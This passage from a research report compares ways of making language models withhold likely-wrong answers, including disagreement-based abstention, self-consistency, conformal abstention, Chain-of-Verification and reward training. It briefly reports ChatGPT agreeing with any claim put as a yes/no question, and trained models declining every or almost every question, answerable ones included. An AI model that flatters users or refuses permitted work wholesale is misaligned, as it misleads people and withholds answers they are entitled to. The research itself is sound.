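| MuSiQue | 0.38 / 0.61 | 0.27 / 0.57 | 0.66 / 0.72 | 0.64 / 0.68 | 0.69 / 0.73 |

DBA does better mainly because it catches more errors. When asked "are you sure?", a model that has just given a wrong answer usually says it is. On Bamboogle, that question caught 37% of Llama 3.3 70B's wrong answers, while DBA-A caught 90%. F1 was 0.51 with the question and 0.92 with DBA-A, and AUROC was 0.63 and 0.91.

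CRAG is the exception, because GPT-5.1 repeated most of its errors there. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the same weakness, with an AUROC of 0.74 for DBA-A and 0.80 for asking "are you sure?".

The last column of the table shows the results of abstaining whenever either method would. On CRAG this works much better than either method alone, so GPT-5.1 evidently expresses uncertainty about some of the errors it repeats. On Bamboogle it works worse than DBA-A alone. The published scores imply that the combination caught no more errors there but withheld five correct answers instead of two.

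### When abstaining on everything scores just as well

DBA's highest F1 scores come from the weakest models, and they are the least informative. When most answers are wrong, even a rule that withholds everything scores well. If e is the share of wrong answers, its F1 is

F1 = 2e ÷ (1 + e)

Qwen3 8B got 88.4% of FRAMES wrong, so withholding every answer scores 0.94, about the same as DBA-A (0.93) and DBA-I (0.94). Their AUROCs are 0.74 and 0.73. GPT-5.1 got only 15% of Bamboogle wrong, so withholding every answer scores 0.27 there, compared with 0.73 for DBA-A.

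| Qwen3 8B (F1 / AUROC) | Withhold everything | "Are you sure?" | DBA-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 0.94 / 0.50 | 0.73 / 0.66 | 0.93 / 0.82 |
| Mintaka | 0.86 / 0.50 | 0.70 / 0.68 | 0.87 / 0.79 |
| HotpotQA | 0.88 / 0.50 | 0.76 / 0.71 | 0.87 / 0.76 |
| CRAG | 0.89 / 0.50 | 0.75 / 0.68 | 0.89 / 0.73 |
| FRAMES | 0.94 / 0.50 | 0.88 / 0.71 | 0.93 / 0.74 |
| MuSiQue | 0.94 / 0.50 | 0.79 / 0.64 | 0.91 / 0.65 |

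Mintaka is the only dataset where DBA-A gets a higher F1 than withholding every answer, and the difference is one point. Its AUROC scores show that it does distinguish right answers from wrong ones, though on MuSiQue it does so hardly better than asking the model "are you sure?". On FRAMES, Qwen3 8B got 34 of 293 questions right, or 12%. DBA-A withholds all but about 40 of the model's answers, and about 19 of those 40 are right. Accuracy therefore rises from 12% to just under half, but a user still couldn't rely on the answers.

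F1 can also rise when a change makes a method worse. Adding "are you sure?" to DBA-A raises Qwen3 8B's F1 but lowers its AUROC on all six sets. On FRAMES, for instance, F1 rises from 0.93 to 0.94 while AUROC falls from 0.74 to 0.67. The combination abstains more often, which F1 hardly penalises when nearly every answer is wrong.

The same check is useful for the older results. Cohen and colleagues had ChatGPT answer simple factual questions from the PopQA dataset, and it got 54% wrong. Telling it to say "I don't know" if unsure gave an F1 of 0.65, lower than the 0.70 for withholding every answer. Cross-examination, repeated three times with a majority vote, scored 0.85. The published precision and recall imply AUROCs of about 0.65 for the prompt and 0.85 for cross-examination, so cross-examination was much better by this measure too.

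### Self-consistency with a better threshold

The majority rule makes self-consistency look very poor. On MuSiQue, its F1 for GPT-5.1 was only 0.09, where DBA-A scored 0.66. (The study gives no AUROC for the majority rule, but its precision and recall imply about 0.52, against 0.72 for DBA-A.)

This is largely because four out of seven is a low threshold. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 70% of the time. That answer will get at least four of seven votes, and so pass, 87% of the time. If the rule required six votes, the wrong answer would pass only 33% of the time, while a right answer that the model gives 95% of the time would still pass 96% of the time.

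Madhwal and colleagues also ran this fairer test. They counted how many of the seven answers agreed with the most common one, tried every threshold from one to seven, and kept the one with the best F1, which was always six or seven. The scores below are averages over Bamboogle, FRAMES and MuSiQue:

| F1 / AUROC | Self-consistency, best threshold | DBA-A |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.83 / 0.72 | 0.92 / 0.74 |
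| Qwen3 32B | 0.89 / 0.75 | 0.92 / 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.89 / 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.67 / 0.76 | 0.61 / 0.73 |

DBA-A is clearly better for Llama and slightly better for the two Qwen models. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only closed model in the comparison, self-consistency scores higher on both measures. Self-consistency caught 68% of Gemini's errors, compared with 55% for DBA-A, although a slightly larger share of DBA-A's abstentions were justified (71% against 67%).

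Two details favour self-consistency here. The researchers seem to have chosen its threshold on the same questions they used for scoring, which makes its F1 somewhat too high. Its score also has several levels, while DBA's has only two, so fewer pairs of answers tie, which tends to raise its AUROC. Still, the claim that DBA beats self-consistency on strong models depends mostly on the majority rule. The fairer test did not include GPT-5.1, and one model is too few to settle which method suits strong models better.

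Self-consistency is also expensive, as *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) points out, because it needs several answers to every question.

### Cost and the choice of method

DBA is expensive too. These are averages over all models and question sets:

| | Calls | Tokens per question | Relative to a direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1 | 833 | 1.0 |
| "I don't know" allowed | 1 | 963 | 1.2 |
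| "Are you sure?" | 2 | 1,054 | 1.3 |
| DBA-A | 4 | 4,702 | 5.6 |
| DBA-I | 6.4 | 4,912 | 5.9 |
| Self-consistency | 8 | 5,420 | 6.5 |

Most of DBA's tokens are input, and providers usually charge less for input than for output. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, DBA-A costs 4.1 times as much as a direct answer, and self-consistency costs 5.3 times as much. Speed may matter more to some users, and the seven samples for self-consistency can run at the same time, whereas each step of DBA-I can start only after the previous one finishes.

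Whether the extra tokens are worth paying for depends on what an error costs. Suppose a company uses GPT-5.1 for questions like those in Bamboogle. A wrong answer costs it $20, an "I don't know" costs $2 because an employee has to look up the answer, and tokens cost $10 per million. For the 123 questions in the set, the published scores imply these totals:

| | Wrong answers shown | "I don't know" | Total cost |
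|---|---|---|---|
| Show every answer | 19 | 0 | $381 |
| "I don't know" allowed | 13 | 9 | $279 |
| "Are you sure?" | 12 | 11 | $263 |
| Look everything up, without the model | 0 | 123 | $246 |
| DBA-I | 10 | 13 | $232 |
| DBA-A plus "are you sure?" | 7 | 17 | $180 |
| DBA-A | 7 | 14 | $174 |

DBA-A is the cheapest method, and tokens make up only about $6 of its total cost. If an error cost less than about $2.70, the company would save money by showing every answer. If an error cost more than about $30, looking everything up would be cheaper, because 6% of the answers that DBA-A lets through are still wrong. "Are you sure?" uses few tokens, but it is never the cheapest method, whatever an error costs.

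The result depends heavily on the questions. On CRAG, about a quarter of the answers DBA-A lets through are wrong. At the same prices, using DBA-A on the 163 CRAG questions would cost about $750, compared with $326 for looking them all up.

These totals also leave out the cost of checking the plans by hand, which was human help that only DBA got. If the company had to pay for these checks, DBA-A would be cheaper than looking up the answers only if each check cost less than about 59 cents. Checking a plan may well take as long as looking up the answer. In practice a model would have to write the plans unchecked, and faulty plans would cause more false alarms.

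The comparison of abstention methods leaves out another option for weaker models, which is to always show the decomposed answer. On Bamboogle, DBA-A lets through about 52 right answers and 7 wrong ones from Llama 3.3 70B, while showing every decomposed answer would give 89 right and 34 wrong. If a right answer scores 1 point and an error loses 1, showing every answer scores 55 and DBA-A scores 45. If an error loses 3 points, showing every answer scores −13 and DBA-A scores 31. Abstaining is better for this model only if the penalty for an error is more than about 1.4 times the credit for a right answer.

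### Abstaining with a statistical guarantee

Users of these methods can't know in advance how often the remaining answers will be right. Conformal abstention is meant to predict this by first testing the model on questions with known answers. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with guarantees on both how often the model answers and how often those answers are right.

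The method needs a set of n calibration questions and an uncertainty score for each answer, such as perplexity. To have the model answer a share 1 − α of questions, the method sorts the n scores from most to least certain and uses the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the cutoff. The model then answers a new question only if its score is at least as certain as the cutoff. If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the n + 1 ranks. The probability that the model answers is therefore at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

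For the second guarantee, let c be the number of calibration questions that the model got right, and m the number of those whose scores pass the cutoff. By the same ranking argument, a new right answer passes with a probability of at least m/(c + 1). Bayes' rule then gives

chance that a shown answer is right ≥ [m/(c + 1)] ÷ [1 − α + 1/(n + 1)] × c/n

In an invented example, there are 999 calibration questions, the model gets 500 right, and the user wants it to answer 60% of the time. The cutoff is then the 600th score. If 430 of the 500 right answers pass it, the bound is 0.858 ÷ 0.601 × 0.501, or about 71%, up from 50% when the model answers everything. If the score were useless, only about 300 right answers would pass and the bound would stay at about 50%, so the guarantee depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

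The second guarantee is also a little weaker than it looks, because the proof treats c/n as the true chance that a new answer is right, when it is only an estimate from the calibration questions. In the example, the estimate's standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. Both guarantees hold on average over questions like the calibration ones, not for any single answer. They could fail if a company calibrated on easy questions and its users asked hard ones.

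Xu and colleagues built a better score from the model's hidden states. It measures how strongly the MLP blocks, which store much of a model's factual knowledge, change the answer's representation. It also measures whether the result resembles those from earlier correct answers. On Google's Gemma 3 4B, this score had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy and P(True) on all six datasets. On Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries, its AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.62 for semantic entropy and 0.50 for P(True). Of the answers shown using this score, an average of 75% were correct.

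The language model needs no retraining, but the score must be trained on labelled answers. Xu and colleagues used 80% of each dataset to build the score and another 10% to set the cutoff. The score also requires access to hidden states, which users of closed models don't have. The conformal procedure would work with any score, including the number of matching answers in self-consistency. It suits DBA less well because DBA's score has only two levels, so the user can't choose how often the model answers.

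## Can the model itself be brought to say that it does not know?

In disagreement-based abstention, the model never has to say "I don't know", because a rule outside the model decides whether to withhold its answer. Madhwal and colleagues told the model to always give an answer, with its best guess if unsure, in both the direct and the decomposed prompts. Their results therefore show that comparing a model's answers can reveal errors, but not that the model notices them. It may sometimes notice, since Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "Unknown" to both sub-questions about Anwer Ali's family even though the prompt asked for a best guess.

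A model that could reliably decline to answer when it does not know would not need a plan, a second answer or a judge. Researchers have tried to make models do this by having them check their own answers, by stating the penalty for errors in the prompt, and by training them.

### Letting the model check its own answer

An early method, Chain-of-Verification, leaves all the checking to the model. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023), the model drafts an answer, writes questions that test the draft, answers them, and then revises the draft. For example, ChatGPT's list of politicians born in New York included Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg. When it was then asked where each was born, it answered Chicago and Boston, and the revised list left both out.

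The main experiments used Llama 65B, with no search engine. The table gives the best version of the method for each task:

| | Draft | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book questions with several answers, F1 against the reference | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Lists of people: right names per list | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Lists of people: wrong names per list | 2.95 | 0.68 |
| Biographies: facts per text | 16.6 | 12.3 |
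| Biographies: share of facts that are right | 56% | 71% |

Checking removed about three-quarters of the wrong names but also a third of the right ones. Only about 17% of the names in the drafts were right, but the model answered about 70% of the check questions correctly. These figures measure different things, since a model can wrongly list Clinton and then correctly answer that she was born in Chicago. Still, they suggest that the model could often state a fact that contradicted its own list.

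The method worked better when the model could not see its draft while answering the check questions. It also worked better with open questions than with yes/no questions. ChatGPT tended to agree with any claim put to it as a yes/no question. That tendency may be why asking "are you sure?" misses so many errors.

Chain-of-Verification has the same weakness as comparing direct and decomposed answers, because its checks draw on the same memory as its draft. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that without outside data the method may confirm a wrong answer. Chain-of-Verification also revises answers instead of withholding them. That works for a list, which the model can shorten, but on a question with a single answer the model has to choose between its draft and its checks. When GPT-5.1's direct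 and decomposed answers disagreed, they were right about equally often, so a model in that position would need to be allowed to give neither answer.

### When one hop is unknown

Suppose a model may answer "unknown" to any sub-question. If it doesn't know who Anwer Ali's father was, the program has no name to put in the blank in the second sub-question. A program that inserted "Unknown" would ask for the father of "Unknown" in a new call that doesn't mention the earlier failure. The safest rule is to stop at the first "unknown" and return "I don't know" as the final answer.

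That rule is sometimes too strict. A model that has forgotten the capital of Luxembourg can still work out which founding EU member has the northernmost capital if it knows that all of Luxembourg lies south of Berlin. An unknown answer should therefore always block a later step that looks up a fact about that answer, but not always a step that compares several items. A model can also know the final answer through a direct link without being able to name the bridge entity.

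The rule can be too lenient as well. If a model answers each of three independent hops whenever it is at least 75% sure, the whole chain may be right only 42% of the time (0.75³). To be 75% sure of the final answer, it would need to be about 91% sure of each hop. So even if the model can decline single hops, a separate decision is still needed on whether to give the final answer.

### Does reasoning help?

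*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that call for abstention, such as those with false premises, missing details or no known answer. Training models to reason before they answer made their abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training concentrates on. Larger models did little better than small ones. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal signals that a problem can't be solved, but their answers don't reflect them, much like those of the models with a commit-abstain circuit.

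A likely reason is that training for reasoning usually rewards correct final answers but not declining to answer. If so, the problem is the reward rather than reasoning itself. OpenAI's o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini both reason before they answer, but gpt-5-thinking-mini declined far more often on SimpleQA. SimpleQA also tests for missing knowledge more directly than AbstentionBench does, because all of its questions have answers, while many of AbstentionBench's do not.

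### Telling the model what an error costs

When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in the prompt, the four frontier models they tested abstained more as the threshold rose, according to Moon. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored lower than a model that abstained on everything, so they still answered too often.

Smaller open models hardly follow the threshold at all. Moon gave 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters short factual questions under differently worded prompts:

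| Prompt | Average share of questions declined |
|---|---|
| Scoring rule with a 75% threshold | 20% |
| The same rule, written as point penalties | 24% |
| The rule plus a request to be brief | 9% |
| Permission to abstain, with no threshold | 55% |
| The rule plus "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | 91% |

With the line in the last row, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less. The models were responding to the wording, but an evaluator who saw only the 91% might think they were adjusting to the risk of error.

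To test whether the models' only difficulty was estimating their chance of being right, Moon showed them one of their own answers with a stated probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but a higher threshold barely changed how often they withheld answers of their own.

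Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, had more success with a longer prompt. It asks the model to state its confidence in each answer, lists principles such as telling the truth and not assuming things without evidence, and states a payoff of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". Whenever the model declined to answer, they asked it again for a best guess to see whether declining had avoided an error. The AUROC in the last column is calculated from their figures as ½(r + k). All the questions come from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects.

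| | Questions answered | Wrong among those | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, plain question | 97% | 53% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 mini, told to say "I don't know" if unsure | 29% | 22% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini, cutoff on stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 8B, plain question | 96% | 68% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 8B, told to say "I don't know" if unsure | 0.2% | 12% | 0.50 |
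| Llama 3 8B, I-CALM | 45% | 52% | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 8B, cutoff on stated confidence | 45% | 57% | 0.64 |

The simple instruction made Llama decline almost every question, including nearly all of those it could have answered. I-CALM avoided this and led to much better choices about which questions to decline. For GPT-5 mini, however, applying an outside cutoff to the model's stated confidence worked slightly better than letting the model decide when to decline.

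The model doesn't seem to calculate with the payoffs either. If a right answer earns a, an error costs b and abstaining earns c, answering pays when

p > (b + c) ÷ (a + b)

Under the standard payoffs, answering scores better on average than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 70%. If an error loses 100 points instead of 1, the threshold rises to 99.4%. When Zong and colleagues made this change for GPT-5 mini, using a prompt without the principles, the share of errors it withheld went from 48% to 47%. They also tried offering 40 points for abstaining, which made abstaining always the better choice, since an answer could earn at most 1. The model then withheld 78% of its errors but still gave about two-thirds of the answers it would have got right. I-CALM leaves experiments with multi-hop questions to future work.

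### Rewarding "I don't know" in training

Training can change how often a model declines to answer, without relying on a particular prompt. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained the reasoning models Qwen3 4B and 8B on requests people had made to chatbots. A larger model compared each reply with web pages. The reward, called a binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR), was 1 if nothing in the reply contradicted the pages and 0 if anything did, so "I don't know" received the same reward as a right answer. The trained models work without the web pages.

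This reward alone would favour declining every question, because declining never scores 0. A second term in the training objective prevents this by penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. At β = 0.001, the value for the 8B model, wrong answers almost disappear, while right answers and "I don't know" stay in their original ratio.

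Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, answers wrongly 36% of the time and declines 4% of the time. If training removed all the wrong answers and kept the ratio of correct answers to refusals the same, the model would answer correctly 94% of the time and decline 6% of the time. On a question it originally answered correctly 1% of the time and declined 4% of the time, it would decline 80% of the time. Real training only partly achieves this, and on new questions the model has to recognise for itself which answers are likely to be wrong.

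These are the results for Qwen3 8B on PopQA, where some figures follow from the published ones by arithmetic:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.4% | 18.0% |
| Wrong | 71.2% | 26.8% |
| "I don't know" | 8.4% | 55.2% |
| Right among questions attempted | 22.3% | 40.2% |

Training lowered the model's share of right answers by 2.4 points and its share of wrong answers by 44.4 points. When the prompt required an answer, its accuracy was 20.6%, against 20.2% before training, so training had not erased its knowledge. Its scores in mathematics, coding and following instructions did not fall much either. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

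This is strong evidence that training can teach a model to decline selectively. But three in five of the answers it still gave on PopQA were wrong. With a penalty of 1 point per error, its score per 100 questions rose from −51 to −9, which is still below the 0 it would get by declining every question.

### When the reward teaches too much caution, or none

The size of the reward for abstaining matters a great deal. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models on medical exam questions with four options, plus "I don't know" as a fifth. The reward was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a variable amount, r, for "I don't know". By the formula above, answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2.

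| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Qwen3 4B: right / wrong / declined | Granite 2B: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 61 / 39 / 0 | 49 / 51 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60 / 33 / 7 | 46 / 46 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 56 / 27 / 16 | 15 / 6 / 78 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48 / 10 / 41 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

When the reward for declining was −0.5, a blind guess among four options did as well as declining, and neither model ever declined. When it was 0.3, Granite declined every question. Granite got 47% right before training, so if it couldn't tell easy questions from hard ones, declining them all was the best response to that reward. Qwen3 4B became more selective, but lost more right answers than Chen's model did. Compared with the untrained model answering every question, its share of wrong answers fell by 22 points and its share of right answers by about 20. The test had only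 about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

On open-ended maths problems, the same kind of training did not teach Granite to decline. Beforehand, it had said "I don't know" to only 0.03% of the problems, so there was almost never an example for training to reward. Jha and colleagues then first trained it on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". It went on to decline 39% of the problems, answering 35% correctly and 26% incorrectly. Without that preparation, it had answered 66% correctly and 34% incorrectly, so wrong answers fell by 8 percentage points but right answers fell by 31.

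Terven and colleagues describe the same obstacle algebraically. Their reward subtracts a penalty τ for every answer, and training compares each sampled reply's reward with the average reward of the others. If all eight samples are answers, the penalty lowers every reward equally and cancels out in the comparison. The model then learns which answers are better but gets no signal that it should have declined.

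They trained Qwen3-14B in four versions of this scheme, with three runs of each, and none of the changes they compared gave a consistent improvement. A second approach left the answering model alone. They trained an additional component on 8,000 of its answers, each marked right or wrong, to judge whether a new answer was correct. The TriviaQA results below cover thresholds of 65% and 85%:

| | Questions answered | Wrong among those |
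|---|---|---|
| Best of the four trained versions | 27.6% | 22.1% |
| Calibrated cutoff on the original model's P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Trained judge of answers | 30.9% | 14.5% |

The judge also took much less time to train, about 1.9 hours for three runs compared with 23.7 hours for the twelve runs of the other approach. It is built from the same Qwen3-14B with a small set of extra trained weights, so it could count as either an outside check or the model assessing itself. In both cases, the decision to withhold an answer comes after the model has written it.

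Automatic grading makes all three error rates somewhat too high. A review of 150 replies found that exact matching had marked 40 correct ones as wrong. Correcting these grades hardly changed the trained judge's advantage on TriviaQA.

### Does the caution carry over?

The trained judge did much worse on NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google. It let few answers through, 43% of those were wrong, and its average score was lower than if it had declined everything. Moon saw a similar failure with a cutoff on P(True). When the cutoff was calibrated on TriviaQA and applied to PopQA at a threshold of 75%, the model would have scored better by always abstaining. Calibrating on PopQA and applying the cutoff to TriviaQA made it too cautious but did less harm.

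Abstention that a model learns in training can also depend on small details of the prompt. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to follow stated thresholds, using examples at 50% and 90%. At a threshold of 75%, the model answered about 1% of questions, but more than 93% when told "Keep your reply to a few words". It also answered fewer questions at a threshold of 30% than at 50%, although it should answer more when the threshold is lower. Training on four thresholds largely corrected the order, but not the effect of asking for brevity.

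Binary RAR is the encouraging exception, because the caution the model learned from ordinary chatbot requests carried over to PopQA and graduate-level science questions. However, Chen and colleagues tested only two sizes of one model family, and Moon's results are a reason to test the trained models with many prompts before relying on them.

### Training on disagreement

None of these training methods uses disagreement between direct and decomposed answers. Chen and colleagues compare replies with web pages, while Jha and colleagues, like Terven and colleagues, use reference answers. The training by Yu and colleagues on HotpotQA is more similar, because it rewarded right answers for agreeing across samples and wrong ones for differing. Madhwal and colleagues cite work by Harsh Raj and others on making models more consistent when the prompt changes.

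A model rewarded only for consistency could learn to repeat its wrong answers in both forms, and comparing the forms would then catch fewer errors. It might be better to train the model to say "I don't know" to questions on which its two answers differ. This would need no reference answers, and the trained model would not need sub-questions. But some direct answers are right even when the two answers differ, so the model would learn to decline some questions it can answer. The training would also not teach it to recognise errors it makes in both forms.
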